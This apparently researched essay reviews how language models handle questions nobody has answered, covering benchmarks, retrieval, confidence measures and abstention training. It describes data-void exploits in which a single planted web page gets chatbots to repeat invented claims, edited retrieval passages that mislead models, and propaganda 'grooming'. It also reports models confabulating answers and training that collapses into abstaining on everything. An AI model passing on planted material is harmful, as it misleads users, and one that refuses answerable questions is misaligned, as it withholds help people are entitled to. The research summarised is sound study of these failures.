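Hallucination rates from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% in September, before the update, and GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. After the update, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had barely changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had added new questions and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. A faulty question can make a good answer look wrong, which would inflate the rate most for a model that seldom guesses. That might explain part of Argon's drop,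 but the published figures don't show which changes caused it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on real questions that nobody had answered. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers at all.

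Next, they had GPT-4o attempt each question and o4-mini judge whether the question was clear, objective and difficult. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. Many are about maths or science, but others involve tasks like identifying a science fiction story from part of its plot.

Before removing the easier questions, o4-mini estimated that experts could solve 78% of the full set on average, and that GPT-4o's answers had a 51% chance of being right. These are only a model's estimates, but they support the suspicion that experts could answer most forum questions that have no reply. Perhaps nobody who knew the answer saw the question, or the answer was too tedious to write up.

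After the filtering, the estimated chance that GPT-4o was right fell to 14%. Nie and colleagues wanted questions that models found hard, so a low success rate on the final 500 was partly a result of how they chose them, and doesn't show that models do badly on unanswered questions in general.

The 500 unsolved questions had no answer key, so Nie and colleagues had models look for mistakes in each other's answers. They first tried this on hard questions with known answers, and found that as models got stronger, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them. The best model's answers passed these automatic checks on 75 of the unsolved questions (15%). People then began to examine the answers that passed and confirmed that some were correct. Others may be wrong, because the checks can rule out bad answers but can't prove that an answer is right.

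A model whose answer fails a check has not necessarily confabulated. A mathematician can also make an honest attempt at an unsolved problem and get it wrong. To measure confabulation, researchers would have to record whether the model presented its attempt as a solution or as a guess.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

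Mathematicians had listed many of these problems as open, but the right reply was sometimes a new answer rather than "nobody knows". This complicates tests of abstention that include unsolved problems. Once someone solves a problem, a model that still calls it open is out of date, but a test with an old answer key would score that reply as correct.

The three withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of the total, but that isn't the model's error rate on open problems. OpenAI chose what to post, and the model could have produced wrong proofs at a much higher rate along the way. This matters less in mathematics than elsewhere because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so anyone with enough skill and time can check it step by step.

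A computer can check the proofs in many of the manuscripts. About 45% of the papers came with proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), a blog about computer-checked mathematics. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes every step in a form that a program can verify, and the program rejects the proof if any step fails. A model can therefore make many bad attempts at a problem without misleading anyone, as long as the program checks them first.

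No such program exists to check whether the tea and the tablet interact. A model could explain clearly and sensibly how the body breaks down each of them, and the two could still interact in a way that nobody has observed. Researchers would have to study people who take both to find out. A person who half remembers a novel, by contrast, can check a model's suggestion against the book. Success on open mathematics problems shows that models can sometimes answer questions that experts haven't, but we can't use it to judge how far to trust an answer that nobody can check.

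### Is error concentrated in silent questions?

The results so far don't show that it is. Each kind of question differs from the one about the tea and the tablet in at least one way that could change how often a model guesses.

| Kind of question | Is the subject familiar? | Is there a published answer? | Do writers say the answer is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous mysteries | Yes | No | Yes, often |
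| Medical questions without the patient | Yes | Usually, once someone restores the details | No |
| Invented bacteria | No, or only half of the name | No | No |
| Obscure facts | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Unsolved forum questions | Often, at least to specialists | No known answer | Sometimes |
| The tea and the tablet | Yes | No | No |

The unsolved forum questions come closest, and some may well be silent questions. But Nie and colleagues selected them for difficulty, and a silent question isn't necessarily difficult. For example, a small trial might settle whether the tea and the tablet interact.

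There is still reason to expect unsupported answers. Models did worst when the subject was familiar and nothing in the question or the training text suggested that they should abstain, as with the missing patients. Questions without a published answer often share both features. But the medical result is from 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon's low guessing rate shows that a current model can recognise many gaps in its own knowledge. Rates of unsupported answers are probably high for some models and low for others.

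Silent questions can account for a minority of a model's errors even if the model gets nearly all of them wrong. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask are silent, and a model gets all of them wrong. If it also gets 5% of the other questions wrong, silent questions account for only about 17% of its errors. They would account for half only if the model got about 1% of the other questions wrong. As models improve on documented questions, silent ones should therefore make up a larger share of their errors, unless models also learn to abstain on them.

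The research still lacks a comparison between questions without a published answer and equally obscure questions with one, using the same model and the same subjects. Researchers could make this comparison with bacterial traits. Münch and colleagues found that databases often leave these traits blank, especially for species with few Google results. A database might record the best growth temperature for one species but not for a close relative. Researchers could ask a model about both species, after a microbiologist had searched the literature to confirm that nobody had published the missing temperature.

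For species with a recorded temperature, researchers would take the questions the model didn't answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong figure instead of abstaining. For the others, they would count how often it gave any definite figure. Temperatures suit this test better than yes-or-no traits, because a model would often guess those right by luck. If the two rates were similar for species with similar numbers of Google results, expert silence would add nothing to the effect of obscurity. If models gave definite figures more often for the unmeasured species, the hypothesis would have its first direct support.

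The scoring would have to allow for good inference. If all the known relatives of a species grow best at around 37°C, a model can reasonably say that the species probably does too, as long as it says that nobody has measured it. Only a figure presented as an established fact would count as an error. With about 400 species in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 50% and 60%.

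## What happens when the model searches the web and finds little?

Many of the error rates cited so far come from models answering from memory. When a chatbot searches the web for an answer nobody has published, its reply depends instead on what the search returns.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to a model along with the question. The chatbot writes search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds text from some of them to the model's input. The model then writes its reply as usual, but can draw on the added text as well as its training. Someone who asks when the local swimming pool opens on Sunday can get the right answer this way even if the hours changed last week.

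Retrieval can help a great deal, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers asked models to judge claims and gave them summaries of the most relevant articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. Accuracy rose by 233% on average. The best combination scored 0.90 out of 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries. But conditions were ideal, because fact-checkers had already checked the claims and the database contained only their articles.

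### Pages on the topic but no answer

A search for the herbal tea and the migraine tablet would probably return pages about each, but none about taking them together. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls the error that can follow "abstention failure". In its example, someone asks about a company's fundraising. The documents cover the right year but not the fundraising, and the model answers anyway.

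Models don't always fail in this way. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models questions along with five passages that a search had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. When instructed to abstain if the passages weren't enough, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. If chatbots did the same on questions that experts leave unanswered, web search would largely solve the problem.

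Other models have done worse. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. When the retrieved text didn't settle the question, every model tested gave many false answers. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Setiawan told the models to use only the passages and to mark each reply as an answer or an abstention. An ordinary chatbot can also answer from memory, and the models in *Sufficient Context* got many questions right even when the retrieved text was insufficient. A chatbot that abstained whenever its search found too little would lose those correct answers.

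The kind of question probably matters too. Many of Setiawan's questions ask for a name, such as who sang a song, and a passage without the name gives the model nothing to copy. But pages on how the body breaks down the tea and the tablet can lead the model to a conclusion about taking them together, even if nobody has tested the combination.

Chatbots also seem to leave fewer questions unanswered now that they can search the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and 0% a year later, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, although the models changed in other ways that year too.

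The rest of the replies refuted the claim, so the share of refutations must have risen from 51% to 65%. Slightly less than half of the lost abstentions therefore became right answers. If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, the chatbots scored about the same in both years (33 and 30 points per 100 questions). If an error subtracts three points, their score fell from −3 to −40.

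NewsGuard gives chatbots no credit for abstaining. Its 40% "fail rate" for June 2025 combines 94 false replies and 38 non-responses out of 330 (NewsGuard, 2025). This is reasonable when a refutation exists and the chatbot could have found it, but a non-response would be the right reply to a question that experts have left unanswered.

### What is a data void?

A search that finds a bad answer is riskier than one that finds no answer. In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd described how this happens in search engines when few reliable pages match a search, a gap they called a data void. Unreliable pages then rise to the top, and people who want to spread a falsehood can exploit this by choosing topics or wordings that reliable writers have neglected. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adapts their five kinds of data void to chatbots, with invented, harmless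 examples of each.

| Kind of data void | Real example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | False claims about who was behind a 2017 shooting in Texas, published before the official information | All the small aircraft at an air show were red |
| New terms | "Crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy theorists spread after mass shootings | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" |
| Outdated terms | "Social justice", which its opponents now write about more than activists do | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, with a new meaning |
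| Split concepts | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles", which led to different sets of pages | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
| Loaded questions | "Did the Holocaust happen?" | Why are governments using 5G towers to push people to rural areas? |

A data void is a shortage of web pages, which can occur even when experts know the answer. Historians have documented the Holocaust in great detail, but few reliable pages addressed the question in the words that deniers use. Questions that experts leave unanswered usually fall into data voids, but so do many that an expert could easily answer.

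The model can also be misled without anyone planning it. A shop that sells the herbal tea might promise on its website that the tea is safe with any medicine. That page would match the question about the tea and the tablet better than anything a pharmacist has written.

### One page as the only evidence

Guerra and colleagues tested how little it takes to fill a data void. They began with 90 invented topics and asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find about each. For most kinds of topic, they kept only those for which the model searched the web and reported finding little or no information. The model could therefore recognise when a search had found little or nothing, at least on the topics that passed this check.

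They then published a single web page on each of 56 topics and put short questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. For the air show, the question was why so many of the small aircraft were red. The page described an "AeroColor Safety Study" by a "Prof. Benji Nato", who had supposedly found that red stands out best in humid haze.

Some 31% of replies used material from the planted page or linked to it. Replies that used or cited the page's content included a warning only 26.8% of the time, so about 22% of all replies passed on invented material without one. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

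A planted page had to be findable to appear in replies. Pages that were on an established site or that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 42.3% of replies. Together with the overall rate, this implies that unsubmitted pages on new sites almost never appeared. Reliable coverage may also have helped keep planted pages out of replies. The page on a topic tied to the heavily reported Epstein files appeared in only 11.1% of replies, though a single topic can't establish the reason.

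These figures don't give the error rate for silent questions. The questions contained the invented terms, so they led almost directly to the planted pages, and most people would never ask about "dual-proof login" unless someone had mentioned it. A reply also counted as a failed attack if it left out the planted material, even if the chatbot had made up its own explanation.

Setiawan's experiment shows a similar effect under tighter control. For some questions, Setiawan edited a passage containing the right answer to give a wrong one, for instance replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The models received the edited passage along with four others that didn't contain an answer, and were told to abstain if the passages weren't enough. The same models had almost always abstained when the answer was missing, but now they answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated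 the planted name and only 3% gave the right one. The models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so current chatbots may do better.

The instruction to abstain didn't cover this case well, because it required the models to check whether the passages contained enough information, and the edited passage seemed to. Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when the answer from the passage conflicted with one it gave from memory. This cut the answer rate to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers to other questions. It would help little with a silent question, because the procedure accepted the passage's answer when the model had no confident answer from memory.

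Models don't seem to be good at judging whether a page deserves trust. In an experiment with BrowseComp, a set of questions that require web searches, Guerra and colleagues found that the odds of ChatGPT retrieving a page were about twice as high if the page used technical terms accurately or gave statistics. The odds were slightly lower if the page had a named author or organisation. These are correlations, but technical terms and statistics are easy to fake, as the page about Prof. Nato shows.

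*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 13 models, a source's popularity changed answers more than its reliability did, although both effects were small. Outside evidence helped most when a model's initial belief was already correct. When experts have left a question unanswered, a model is unlikely to start with a well-founded belief, so it may be at its worst at weighing what it finds.

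### Gaps in the news, or deliberate grooming?

The best-known dispute about data voids concerns Russian propaganda from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish tens of thousands of pro-Kremlin stories a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims a third of the time.

In *AI and Data Voids*, an article for the website Lawfare, Sadeghi (2025) attributes this to "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web to change what chatbots write. Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a meeting in Moscow that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims.

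One of Sadeghi's examples is an invented Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Russian state media reported that he had been killed in a Russian strike on a Ukrainian city in January 2025. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no F-16 instructor by that name. Before the Russian reports, the name had been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story as fact.

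Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's test. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 replies.

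Only 21 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of those with links warned readers about the claim or connected it to disinformation, but ten presented it as a matter of "conflicting reports".

Of the 160 replies about the obscure stories, 20 linked to Pravda, but none of the 96 about widely debunked claims did. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots used Pravda because they could find little else. They say successful grooming would have produced links on all kinds of topics. They add that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin stories indiscriminately and don't seem to look for neglected topics.

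The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 416 replies suggests. All 34 links came from five of the questions, and 28 came from Copilot, which often repeated the same link. Data voids also explain the links better than the false answers. Based on the published percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 replies that supported a false claim, and it never linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is an unlikely cause because several chatbots supported the same false claims, but they didn't test this.

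The gap between 33% and 5% also partly reflects differences in how the two groups ran their tests. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots using only false claims from Pravda, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four and included well-known topics. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions and that it included in its count some replies that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Sadeghi describes the same replies as repeating the claims "as fact".

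The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Sadeghi also reports that chatbots do well on heavily covered events, such as the massacre in Bucha, and badly where reliable coverage is scarce. They disagree mainly about motive, which matters for deciding whether to block propagandists or pay for more journalism, but matters less to someone when the only page that answers their question is a bad one. Guerra and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a propagandist who picks a topic with little coverage doesn't need to flood the web.

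More recent results are better. The US radio network NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots refuted the stories about three quarters of the time. They also failed less often than search engines, though NPR had to judge the two by different standards. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. NewsGuard had written a fact check of each story, so none of these were questions that experts had left unanswered.

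One question, however, did lack a reliable answer: how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media" and not from audited data. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, Copilot cited an article that claimed 8 million signatures and came from a site in a network of fake news outlets. So two chatbots that can both search the web may treat the same poor evidence very differently.

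### Before and after a fact check

If models make these errors because nobody has published the answer, the errors should become rarer once somebody does. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came close to a natural experiment. It asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. Full Fact (2026) reports 39 major errors over five months. Most of the errors it lists from before publication don't appear among those from afterwards. The table shows four claims on which at least one model was still wrong.

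| Claim | Wrong before the article | Wrong after the article |
|---|---|---|
| A fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A video of a 2025 march shows one in 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
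| An AI-generated video of a cost of living protest is real | Grok | Grok |

Even on these stubborn claims, the number of errors fell from 12 to 5. This fits the idea that a published answer helps, but other news outlets may also have covered the same claims, or the companies may have updated their models. Chance would also produce some improvement. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini's replies to the same question differed 17% of the time on average, so a model might well correct a wrong answer without any new information. Full Fact could have allowed for this by asking again, after the same delay, about false claims that nobody had checked.

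Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. It tested the models through their APIs, and the public apps may behave differently. Many of the errors were about whether an image or video was real, which depends on more than finding the right text.

A chatbot can also search, find weak evidence and say so too late. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. It mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

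Chatbots can leave out needed caveats even when reliable sources exist. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A reader who knew an answer might be out of date could check it against an official page.

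## Which methods get a model to abstain, and do they work here?

Nobody can check a chatbot's answer about the herbal tea and the migraine tablet against an official page, so it matters more that the model abstains when it should. Researchers have tried measuring the model's confidence, telling it how wrong answers will be penalized, training it to abstain, and letting it give a partial answer. They tested nearly all of these methods on questions with an answer key, because without one they can't tell whether the model should have abstained.

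### Reading a model's confidence

A system can abstain by replacing answers that have low confidence scores with "I don't know". Developers can get the score by asking the model how sure it is, or by looking up the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True", a method known as P(True). Or they can train a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right.

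The probability of the words can mislead, because a model that is certain of a fact may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get around this by comparing meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
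2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over all the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

If all ten answers name Portugal as the country of fado music, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Now suppose the question is how much the hospital paid the family to settle, and six answers give $2 million, three give $1 million and one gives $500,000. The entropy is then (0.6 × 0.51) + (0.3 × 1.20) + (0.1 × 2.30), or about 0.90. Ten different amounts would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. In a real example, Llama 2 linked the stard10 protein to cell movement on one run, meiosis on another and fat metabolism on a third, so the method correctly flagged the question.

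Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word probabilities, P(True) and a probe each scored about 69% or 70%. The step that groups answers by meaning isn't perfect. When Llama 2 dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others, the program counted these as two different meanings. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, to make the score less sensitive to such judgements.

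Semantic entropy doesn't require known correct answers, so developers can apply it to questions that experts leave unanswered. It should work fairly well for the settlement, because nothing in the training text makes one sum more likely than another and the model's guesses will probably vary.

### The same mistake every time

Agreement among a model's answers is a useful signal only if its mistakes vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts with wrong answers that changed. The table shows how often each method ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, averaged over four fairly small models and two sets of questions.

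| Method | Mistakes that vary | Mistakes that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 75% | 56% |
| P(True) | 79% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 89% | 75% |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 92% | 83% |

When a model repeated the same mistake, semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing. Identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like identical right ones, and some right answers vary a little, which makes them look more doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

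Larger models won't necessarily fix this. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that mistakes that varied became much rarer as size increased, but repeated mistakes stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Adding a second model helped because the two seldom made the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one.

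That figure comes from trivia and science questions, where the second model may have learned the answer. Neither model can have learned the answer to a question that experts leave unanswered. Two models trained on the same articles about herbal teas may both answer every time that the tea in question is safe with the tablet. Checks based on agreement should therefore catch an invented sum or date more easily than a yes-or-no answer that follows a general pattern.

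### Do models act on their confidence?

A model can have a useful signal without acting on it, like the Polish models that recognised invented athletes but described them anyway. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that other models do act on such a signal. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence, then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording, or how closely it matched text a search could retrieve. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

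To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They found a pattern in that activity that distinguished high confidence from low, and added or subtracted it while the model was choosing. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions with the pattern added and 66.5% with it subtracted.

The models were not good at choosing which extra questions to abstain on. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it still answered was 53.7% at the high-confidence setting and only 59.2% at the low one. For GPT-4o, the option to abstain cut wrong answers from 36.3% of questions to 13.4%, and right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. GPT-4o lost about three right answers for every two mistakes it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

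Kumaran and colleagues also looked for signs that Gemma's abstentions drew on some knowledge of the truth beyond its confidence, and found none. If the same holds for silent questions, a model will abstain only when its confidence falls. Familiarity with the tea and the tablet may be enough to keep that confidence high.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Students guess more or less freely depending on how examiners mark wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. In their SimpleQA experiment, mentioned earlier, they tested four models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for an error. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. The table gives the mean scores at a penalty of 1.

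| | Rule not stated | Not stated, with check | Rule stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and so did the check. But when nobody states a rule, the check lowers GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

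The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Newer models may do better. The instruction to guess worked more reliably. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two thirds of the questions when it was told nothing about the scoring, but only 1.5% when it was told to make a best guess.

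Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models hardly reacted to penalties on maths, medical and science questions. Warned of penalties as high as 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. The kind of question may explain the difference. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model may fail to recall. But a model can nearly always produce some chain of steps for a maths problem, or pick the likeliest of four diagnoses. The question about the tea and the tablet looks more like these, because the model has plenty of material to reason from.

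A more elaborate prompt can help. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to state its confidence, tells it the scoring rule, and adds five norms such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. After each abstention, the researchers had the model guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects.

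| Method | Answer rate | Share of given answers that were wrong | Right answers not withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |

Simply telling models to say "I don't know" gave the lowest error rate, but it suppressed more than half of the right answers and made a small Llama model abstain on 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM avoided this problem. It did slightly worse than a simple cutoff for GPT-5 mini, but averaged over three models, it was 28.7% better than the cutoff at separating mistakes from right answers.

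Zong and colleagues tested only questions with verifiable answers and excluded those that nobody can answer. The norm about evidence fits questions that experts leave unanswered well, and it would be easy to try. But the payoffs only change how confident a model must be before it answers, so they can't correct overconfidence.

### Training a model to hold back

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions can't undo what training has taught, so they change the training. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. They train a separate model for each value of λ.

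On hard maths problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers only from 88.5% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only 63% right, losing about three right answers for every mistake it avoided.

Medical questions were much harder for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Researchers trained it on short exam questions, then tested it on others of the same type and on MedQA, an exam whose long patient descriptions were not in its training data.

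| Penalty | Answer rate, same type | Wrong, same type | Accuracy of answers, same type | Answer rate, MedQA | Wrong, MedQA | Accuracy of answers, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

At a penalty of 5, hardly any answers were wrong, but the model answered only about one question in 14. A stronger model would have more answers worth giving. What the model learned about abstaining carried over imperfectly to a new exam format. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of questions in the familiar format and 76% in the new one.

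When the penalty was mild, the model at least tended to abstain on harder questions. On the 154 maths problems that the model trained at a penalty of 1 usually declined, the model trained without a penalty was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On the problems declined at a penalty of 10, which included many easy ones, it was right 75.2% of the time.

One way to recover answers lost to abstention is to ask the most cautious model first and pass each question it declines to a less cautious one. On the maths problems, a chain of five models got 90% right. But a chain that ends with a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers hardly ever abstains (0.07% of the time here), so the models would pass along a question that experts leave unanswered until one of them guessed. Stopping one model earlier left 4.6% of problems unanswered and cut wrong answers from 10.0% to 6.9%.

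Training can also make a model abstain too often. A penalty of 20 made one abstain on every logic puzzle. *KARL* traces this kind of collapse to the way the training method compares several replies to the same question. When the replies are a mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know", abstaining always earns the higher reward, and such mixtures dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Once every reply is "I don't know", all of them earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the problem mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. Collapse isn't inevitable, however. With a penalty of 10, one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models at first abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but this later fell to 10% while the model still declined most of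 the hard ones.

Later methods adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and replaces the 0 with 1 − 2p. Abstaining on a question the model never gets right earns 1, as much as a correct answer, while abstaining on one it always gets right earns −1. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses 1 − p for models that search the web, where a wrong answer earns 0, and lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often. Without that reduction, both rules make abstaining the better choice exactly when p is below 50%. They change how strongly training pushes the model toward the better choice, but not this threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate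 rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

It's less clear that training gives a model a better sense of what it doesn't know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with the model it started from, using a confidence cutoff so that both answer the same share of questions. With a good cutoff, most of the trained model's advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones disappeared. The remaining advantage came mainly from better answers.

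Silent questions can enter this kind of training only if somebody labels them by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, comes close to this. It generates factual questions from public sources and keeps an answer only if public information settles it reliably. Otherwise the correct response becomes "I don't know". The relabeled questions include those that depend on one particular source, such as the calories in a product, and undated questions about current figures. But every question began with a public source, so the collection can't include topics that nobody has written about. A model might also learn to abstain when a question lacks a date, which wouldn't help with the tea and the tablet.

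### Less precise answers, and reasons for not answering

A model that can't reliably give a precise answer may still be able to give a correct, broader one. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, ask a model the same question 20 times and look for the most precise answer that at least 16 of the replies support. If the replies give different birthdays for Einstein but agree on 1879, they train the model to answer "1879". If too few replies agree even on a broader answer, they train it to say "I don't know".

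On dates of birth and death, the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 56% for the smallest of four models and from 50% to 63% for the largest, Gemma 4 31B. A vague answer is more likely to be correct, so a second score rewards precision, gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts 1 for an error. On a scale where a perfect answer gets 100, Gemma improved from −3 to 16. Shortening all of Gemma's original answers to the year would have scored 30, but the three smaller models did better than that kind of fixed rule.

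The method can also backfire, as it did with Gemma. On new kinds of questions, the automatic comparison rated the original model's answer above the retrained model's in 1,103 cases. In 916 of those, the original model had abstained and the retrained one had answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh point out that their method measures how consistent a model's answers are, and that consistent answers can be false.

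A less precise answer suits some questions that experts leave unanswered. A chatbot that doesn't know the settlement could give the usual range for similar cases and say that the terms of this one are confidential. For the tea and the tablet, there is no less precise answer between "safe" and "unsafe", but the model can still report what researchers know about each.

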